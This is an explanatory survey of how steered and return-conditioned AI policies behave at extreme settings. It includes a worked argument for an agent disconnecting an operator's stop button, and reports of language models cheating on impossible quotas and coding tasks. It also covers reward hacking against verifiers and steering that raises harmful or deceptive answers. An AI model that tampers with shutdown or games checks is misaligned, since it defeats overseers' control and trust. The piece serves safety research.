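If the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 82 and 70 at a coherence of 78, the method gives 65. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the coefficient rises, as Bas and Novak found. The search would not work on the trait score, which rises and then falls.

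The ranking of steering methods can change with the coherence level at which they are compared. For Qwen2.5-7B at a coherence of 80, a plain difference-of-averages vector scored 74.8 and a trained vector scored 71.6. At the higher coherence that prompting achieves, the trained vector scored higher, with 48.8 against 34.8. Izawa and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the best achievable trait score over all coherence levels from 80 upwards.

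### Noise in the vector

A steering vector also contains accidental differences between the two sets of examples, and the coefficient multiplies those too. This random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a vector built from four times as many examples adds the same amount of noise at twice the coefficient. Bas and Novak saw a similar pattern for a vegan persona. Vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones, and the text didn't collapse until the coefficient was higher still.

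Izawa and colleagues also blame noise, but a different kind. Researchers usually add the vector to the residual stream, the main channel that carries the combined output of all earlier layers, so the vector includes much that is unrelated to the trait. The team found three attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to all six traits, and steered only those.

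This gave the best trait score at a coherence of 80 or more in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama 3.1 8B. The humour score in Qwen was 61, compared with 18 for the usual method. The three exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and steering the residual stream at a different point worked better for them. Those traits may depend on more of the network than style does.

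### Steering only some tokens

Ordinary steering pushes every token by the same amount. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. For a sycophantic answer, the changes were large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

They therefore trained a small function to set the coefficient for each token from that token's own activations:

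h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v.

The weights w, the number b and the vector v are trained so that the steered activations match those that a prompt produces. The table gives average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Layers steered | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, same for every token | One | 49.8 | 30.2 |
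| Trained vector, same for every token | One | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| Trained vector, set for each token | One | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| Trained vectors, same for every token | All | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Trained vectors, set for each token | All | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Prompting | None | Not measured | 95.7 |

Setting the coefficient for each token helps a lot when only one layer is steered. But a better vector accounts for most of the gain at a coherence of 80, and the choice of tokens matters much less when the steering is spread over all layers. Many small pushes may do less harm than one large push, because the layers in between can partly correct each one. In the single-layer tests, steering made the activations less like prompted ones at the steered layer, but more like them in later layers.

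Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, choose tokens with a simpler rule. They measure how far each activation lies along an honesty direction and leave it alone if it is above a threshold m. If its position ρ is below m, they move it by

2α × (m − ρ).

With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1, and a token at 2 stays at 2. The tokens furthest on the wrong side move the most.

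They tested this rule, a related one and uniform steering on models whose system prompts told them to be dishonest or dismissive. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. All three methods restored much of the honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, with similar coherence scores of 87 to 89. But uniform steering lowered scores on tests of general ability the most, and it made the model repeat itself much more in conversations of five or ten turns. Coherence scores for single answers can therefore fail to reflect damage that builds up over a conversation.

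### Adding several vectors

A user may want an answer that is both concise and in French. The usual approach, which *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to add the vectors, each with its own coefficient:

h + α₁ × v₁ + α₂ × v₂.

Adding two steering vectors at once can create a corner, an untested combination of coefficients that may each work alone. If both additions have length 3, the activation moves about 4.2 units when they are at right angles and 6 when they point the same way. Two coefficients each tuned to just below the point of collapse can therefore exceed it together.

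Vectors that are not at right angles also interfere with each other. If the cosine similarity between two vectors of equal length is 0.5, adding one unit of the first also moves the activation half a unit along the second. The output then shows more of the second trait than its coefficient alone would produce, or less if the similarity is negative.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors at once lowered trait expression by at least 15% with every method tested. Many answers were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated the other. Scaling the vectors to the same length made the text more coherent but tended to worsen the imbalance.

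*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding steering vectors together works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. The vectors for the answer's language and for bypassing the model's refusals were nearly at right angles and combined well. Language and conciseness combined less reliably at later layers, where their vectors were more similar.

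The two papers used different traits and models, so the angle between the vectors may explain only part of the disagreement, but designers can calculate that angle before they run the model. Similarly, two conditions in a diffusion model combine well when each changes its own part of the output. Even when two vectors are at right angles, so that neither pushes directly along the other, adding both moves the activation further from its starting point than either would alone. The later layers may then respond to the combination in a way that neither vector produces by itself.

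## Safety consequences of extreme settings

At an extreme setting, a policy may become incompetent, as when an over-guided robot falls over or a strongly steered language model writes gibberish. It may also return to its usual behaviour and drop a restraint that the user requested, or stay competent but do something nobody wanted. Competent behaviour with the wrong aim can be mistaken for success, whereas incompetence is usually easy to notice.

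### Which outcomes experiments have found

The most common result of an extreme setting is incompetent behavior. High target returns made RvS and DT-Concat perform badly, high guidance weights ruined images, and large steering coefficients made text incoherent. The harm depends on what the system controls. Incoherent text rarely hurts anyone, but a 9 kg robot can injure someone if it loses its footing at nearly 4 m/s.

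Returning to default behaviour is harmless for some requests and dangerous for others. Decision Transformer kept a walking robot upright at very high targets because the targets had little effect on its behaviour. If a force limit has as little effect on a policy, the policy will still do its task competently, but without limiting its force. The robot arm that broke its 5.5 N limit did respond partially, slowing down but not by enough.

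Some policies have also competently done the wrong thing, though not because of an extreme value. When Fang and colleagues gave robots a new instruction in a familiar scene, the robots often completed the wrong task skilfully. People disagree more about whether an extreme value could lead a policy to a harmful new strategy. The main argument that it could is about target scores.

### Why a very high target might lead to tampering

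Suppose an agent earns one point per step for up to 200 steps, but an operator usually presses a stop button after 100. In 0.1% of the recordings, someone had disconnected the button, and the agent ran for all 200 steps. A user now asks for 200 points. By the formula for a return-conditioned policy, the agent disconnects the button with probability

0.001 / [0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − p)],

where p is the chance that the operator presses a working button.

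| Chance that the operator presses the button | Chance that the agent disconnects it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

If the operator rarely presses the button, most 200-point recordings are ordinary, and requesting 200 points barely changes the agent's behaviour. If the operator almost always presses it, most 200-point recordings involve tampering, and the agent imitates them.

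If no recording reached 200 points, the result depends on how the network extrapolates. To tamper, the network would have to combine two facts it had learned separately, that the button ends the scoring and that disconnecting it prevents this. Even then it might not tamper, because the formula also weights each action by how often the recorded players took it. Tampering becomes likely only if the network assigns an even lower probability to ordinary play producing 200 points than to a player disconnecting the button.

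The argument also depends on the scoring. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, nobody can ask for more than a win, and the policy will imitate ordinary wins.

Designers can also lower the temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely actions more often. If the chance of tampering is 0.1% at each step, the chance of tampering at least once in 1,000 steps is 63%. Halving the temperature roughly squares the odds, so the chance falls to about one in a million per step and 0.1% overall. This works only while tampering is the unlikely action, and in the last row of the table, a lower temperature would make tampering more likely.

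*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a decision transformer is more dangerous in careless hands than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because a user can easily set a target far above any performance in its training data. Exact targets also have an advantage, since a careful user can request just as much performance as the model can give.

### The case for conditioning on high reward

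In 2022 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued that conditioning on high reward is safer than training a model to maximise it. An optimiser may find a strange way to score highly, while a conditioned model imitates the high-scoring people in its training recordings. If those people never knocked over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward doesn't penalise it. The same applies to cheating and resisting shutdown. Learning from recordings also avoids the need to try dangerous actions during training.

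A model that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considered adding the agent's own episodes to the recordings and continuing to train. This could improve the agent's play, but it could also make bad behaviour look normal over time.

Marks compared several ways to set the target. A fixed score is simple but does not rise as the agent improves. Marks was more nervous about favouring actions more strongly the higher their reward, which comes close to maximising reward. Marks preferred to use a percentile of past rewards, such as the 95th. This approximates a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary behaviours instead of searching for the best one.

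Marks did not claim to have proved any of this. An unfamiliar input could still produce unfamiliar behaviour, and bad actions might differ only slightly from good ones. As weak evidence of stability, Marks noted that image and language models still produced normal-looking output from nonsense prompts.

### One exploit and the percentile

One objection to the percentile rule concerns what happens after the agent finds an exploit. Suppose the agent's scores are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, so the 95th percentile is about 125, and then a bug gives it 10,000 points. A critic argued that the model would revise its estimate of the whole score distribution, so the estimated 95th percentile would jump towards 10,000 and the agent's behaviour would change immediately.

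Marks replied that software would calculate the percentile from stored episodes, so the model's own estimate would not matter. With 10,000 episodes, one exploit moves the 95th percentile by less than a tenth of a point. The exploit is also only one of the 500 episodes in the top 5%, so a model that imitates those episodes would repeat it about 0.2% of the time.

This reply is convincing about the first exploit, but the exploit can still spread. If the agent imitates its top 5% exactly, and each round of 10,000 new episodes replaces the old ones, the share of episodes that use the exploit grows by a factor of 20 per round, from 0.01% to 0.2%, 4%, 80% and then 100%. Marks expected a gradual rise like this and hoped that people would notice it in time to give negative feedback. Marks also suggested always drawing a fixed share of the training episodes, such as half, from people. In this simple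 model, that would cut the growth factor from 20 to 10 but wouldn't stop the spread.

The effect of one exploit also depends on how many episodes are stored and how the rule sets the target. With only 20 stored episodes, the exploit would be the entire top 5%. If the target were the average of the top 5% instead of its lower edge, one exploit among 10,000 episodes would raise the target from 131 to about 151, a score that only about four ordinary episodes in 10,000 reach.

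A reasonable starting target can also become extreme during an episode. The critic worried that an agent that fell behind might gamble on an exploit to catch up. Marks answered that the network learns to imitate past episodes with a given score, not to maximise its chance of reaching that score. That is true of its training, but after a bad start the remaining target may still be one that few or no recorded episodes cover.

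### What policies have done at very high targets

In the published tests of return-conditioned policies, scores levelled off or collapsed when the target rose above the recorded returns. One test came close to the situation in the tampering argument because it used the Atari game Qbert, which has a known bug that gives a player unlimited points. When Nguyen and colleagues set a very high target in Qbert, their repaired policy still scored far below a professional gamer, so it can't have exploited the bug much.

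These results are evidence against the claim that high targets lead small return-conditioned networks to invent exploits, but they are much weaker evidence about more capable models. The simulated robots had no off switch to disable, and a network that can barely make a robot walk is unlikely to find a way to tamper with anything. Performance may also level off only because the network ignores the target, and RADT seems to have lost that protection.

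The risk is greater when a system searches for high estimated reward. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy proposes N actions, and a second model, the verifier, predicts which is best. As N increased, the predicted reward of the chosen action rose, but in one set of tasks its clean reward, which excludes the verifier's errors, stayed near zero. The robot chose some unsafe actions even though the verifier predicted the violation, because the task score outweighed the penalty. Rejecting every action that the verifier predicts to be unsafe would prevent these choices. But increasing N also led the robot to choose more unsafe actions that the verifier wrongly rated as safe, and no rule based on the verifier's predictions can filter those out.

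### Goals that honest work cannot reach

Language models have cheated when given goals that they could not reach honestly. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put models in the role of a sales assistant on the last day of the quarter. There were too few valid sales to meet the quota, but the assistant could meet it by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. Of the eight settings, this was among the three with the highest average rates of cheating.

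Anthropic has run similar tests with impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

These results support part of the tampering argument, since capable models sometimes break rules when a request leaves no honest way to succeed. But a sales quota is a familiar kind of request, and it is a problem because it is infeasible. The exploit was also readily available, and every run used the same quota, so the experiment can't show whether a more extreme quota would have led to more cheating.

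Marks proposed testing agents in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In one, the agent is rewarded for tomatoes that look watered and can cheat by putting a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted these games for language models, which earned high visible rewards but did worse on the hidden safety goals. Further training on the visible reward increased that reward but did not improve safety, and sometimes reduced it. These agents were not conditioned on a target return, so the comparison Marks wanted between percentile targets and ordinary reward maximisation remains open.

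### Reasoning effort

Many language models let the user choose how much effort the model spends on reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. All six models cheated more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

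The pattern was less regular within particular tasks. Every model had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced cheating. In the sales task, the two Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The Claude models' cheating rates were also highest, or tied for highest, with reasoning switched off.

Developers offer these effort levels as normal options, so the results cover the ends of a supported range, not values beyond it. The results still show that a test at one effort level may not predict behaviour at another. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the safety results for the standard reasoning model as strong proxies for the pro version, which runs more computation in parallel, and did not repeat the tests.

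### The most harmful steering strength

The clearest example of competent, harmful behaviour at high settings comes from activation steering. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B 313 harmful requests at each of five steering strengths. They counted only harmful answers that scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

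| Steering strength | Harmful, coherent answers | Share of the 313 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 9% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37% |
| 3 | 40 | 13% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the decline in harmful answers to a loss of coherence. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at 3, and only 4 at 5. The lack of harmful answers at 5 therefore doesn't show that the model was safe. At a strength of 3, it was still far from safe, as 40 of its 63 coherent answers (63%) were harmful.

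The count peaks in the middle because it depends on two things that move in opposite directions:

harmful answers = share that are coherent × share of coherent answers that are harmful.

At a strength of 1, this is 100% × 0.3%, or 0.3%. At 3, it is 20% × 63%, or about 13%. Any harm that requires a working model is likely to follow a similar curve, and the worst setting will be close to the strongest one at which the model still works, though where that peak falls will vary. Cao and colleagues tested only five strengths on one model and do not claim that any strength is the most harmful in general.

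The result doesn't extend to harms a policy can cause without competence. For example, a robot that swings its arm wildly may do more damage the less control it has.

Whether strong steering causes harm depends on its direction. In a separate test at a strength of 3, a control vector produced no harmful answers, and nearly all were coherent. Across six models, the harmful vectors at that strength raised the rate of harmful, coherent answers from at most 3% to between 11% and 58%. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, while steering towards complicated formatting rules often failed. A harmful trait may therefore become strong well before the text becomes incoherent.

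### Training that selects among ready-made policies

A policy can behave well throughout its trained range and badly elsewhere without any failure of skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that do this on purpose. They treat a model as a mixture of N policies:

π(y | x) = w₁ × π₁(y | x) + … + w_N × π_N(y | x),

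where x is the prompt, y is the answer and the weights w add up to one. Each policy can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning may then change the weights and leave the policies themselves as they were.

In a simplified version where training adjusts only the weights, every policy with less than the highest average reward on the training prompts provably disappears eventually. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started out most common grows relative to the others.

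A policy that respects force limits everywhere and one that respects them only in the trained range earn the same rewards during training, so those rewards give no basis for choosing the safer one. Suppose a robot's model is a mixture of three policies, with 20% of the weight on one that always respects a force limit, 40% on one that respects only limits in the trained range, and 40% on one that ignores all limits. Within the trained range, the first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. Training removes the third policy, but it also favours the second over the first, only because the second started with more weight.

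Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea with multiple-choice questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

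A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels. After training on labels A, D and F, the model correctly answered about 60% of the questions with those labels and none of the others.

In a third version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions only up to its own cut-off of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions moved most of the weight to the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because, by design, none of the three policies answers them. The experiment still shows that a developer could keep fixing failures as they appear without preventing the next one.

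These models are artificial, and most of the experiments used one set of school-level questions, explicit labels and characters who state their names. The effect also appeared in larger models, when two different sets of questions replaced the labels, and when the language of the reasoning replaced the names, but the researchers found it hard to make all these changes at once. They do not claim that failures in ordinary models arise in the same way. Their results show that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere, but they don't establish how often this happens.

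### Comparing safeguards

| Safeguard | What it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the condition | Values beyond the trained range | Corners, and harm within the range |
| Training at the extremes | Behaviour at the extremes chosen | Values further out |
| Coverage checks | Unfamiliar requests | Familiar requests that lead to harm |
| Testing the whole range | Failures at the tested settings | Rare failures and untested combinations |

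Clipping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest allowed one. It takes little compute, but software has to apply it at every step if the condition changes during an episode, as a return-to-go does. Separate limits on each condition still allow extreme combinations, such as full speed with a full turn.

Clipping can also weaken a safety limit. If a robot arm was trained on force limits of 6.5 to 9 N and a user asks for 5.5 N, clipping would raise the limit to 6.5 N while the user believed it was 5.5 N. For safety limits, rejecting an out-of-range request is safer than clipping it.

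A cap on steering strength is hard to choose. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) follows earlier work in setting the added vector to about 15% of the size of the activation. But in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), using the same coefficients at a later layer, where the activations were larger, made the added vector about 2.5 times larger, and the text became incoherent. The vector had grown in proportion to the activations, so even a cap defined as a percentage may not carry over between layers.

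A single cap on steering strength also applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) steers models that take images and text towards refusing harmful requests. Stronger fixed steering reduced harmful answers but made the models refuse too many harmless requests. Setting the strength from an estimate of each request's risk gave a better balance.

**Training at the extremes** gives the network examples of what to do there. Conservative regularisation does this for high target returns by pairing them with the actions in the best recordings. Designers have to decide what the right response is, and for an infeasible request it may be to give up. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offered this option in the prompt, without any training. When told to skip a task they could not solve, every model except Grok invented an answer less than 3% of the time in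 a data-entry test, and Grok did so 7% of the time. The option helped less in coding tasks. Explicitly banning the specific exploit nearly eliminated cheating in the sales task, but developers can't ban an exploit they have not foreseen.

**Coverage checks** estimate whether a request resembles the training data. The check by Jung and colleagues ranks new goals by how familiar they are, but familiarity is a poor guide to harm, since an exploit already in the recordings would pass. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) found a similar weakness in checks on a steered model's activations. Under stress, steering could keep pushing the activations in a consistent direction and still fail to produce the intended behaviour.

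**Testing the whole range** is the only one of these safeguards that measures harm directly, but the choice of test points matters. If Cao and colleagues had tested only strengths of 1 and 5, they would have found one harmful answer in 626 and missed the 117 at a strength of 2.5. Tests therefore need points inside the range as well as at its ends. They also need separate scores for harm and competence, so that a collapse in competence is not mistaken for safety.

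A model that gives no harmful answers to 313 requests could still have a true harmful-answer rate of about 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in alignment tests does not prove that a model is reliable across settings.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Five conditions with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, of which only 32 put every condition at its minimum or maximum. Testing those 32 is practical and will catch some failures, but it would miss a peak in unsafe behavior at intermediate values. Testers therefore also need to sample intermediate values and add more points wherever the results change sharply.
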